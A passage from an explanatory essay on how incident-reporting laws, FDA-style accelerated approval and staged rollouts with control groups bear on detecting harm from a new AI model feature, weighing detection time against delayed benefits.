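None of these laws requires a company to keep a comparison group. Even if the company in the example reported every severe loss, regulators would see only that there were about 4,000 a year among its users. If they also knew that it had 100 million users, they could calculate a rate of 40 per million, but they could not tell how many of those losses would have happened without the feature. The increase from 2,000 the previous year would suggest that something had gone wrong, but the cause might be the feature, a wave of forged invoices, or people giving their assistants riskier work.

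The deadlines also start when a developer discovers an incident, so they don't speed up discovery. In the Medicare case described earlier, up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach.

### What waiting costs

Measuring the outcome before launch would prevent some harm, but it would also delay useful products for people who need them. Accelerated approval has brought drugs to patients about three years earlier, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025). Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 additional years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each. But Kallus and Mao cite an estimate that the heart drugs tested in CAST, which doctors had prescribed based on a surrogate, caused 50,000 excess deaths in the United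 States.

For the assistant, the company can choose whether to launch the feature to most users or withhold it from most users. The table compares launching to 95 million people and withholding from 5 million with launching to 5 million and withholding from 95 million. As before, it assumes that losses are discovered immediately.

| | 95 million get the feature | 5 million get the feature |
|---|---|---|
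| Time for an 80% chance of detecting the increase | 7 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Additional losses by then | 260 | 11 |
| User-years without the feature | 0.7 million | 10 million |

The feature causes one additional loss for every 50,000 user-years. If a severe loss costs its victim $10,000 on average, that comes to 20 cents per user a year, which most people would probably accept for an assistant that gets 4% more done. At $1 million per loss, the cost is $20 per user a year, which many would not accept. These averages don't show that almost all of the cost falls on about 2,000 people a year, most of whom never knew they were taking the risk.

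The company doesn't know any of these rates on day 14, so its choice depends on how bad it thinks the harm could be. A broad launch with a control group makes sense for a change to email wording, where waiting would mostly mean losing benefits. A feature that removes a safeguard could turn out much worse than the example, which is a good reason to start with the smaller group.

A broad launch also relies on the company to act on what it learns. Before the 2022 reform, the FDA took 30 months to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, after its manufacturer objected. A software company can switch off a feature in minutes, but doing so means going against the team that built it and the many users who like it. Switching it off also won't recover money already sent to a thief.
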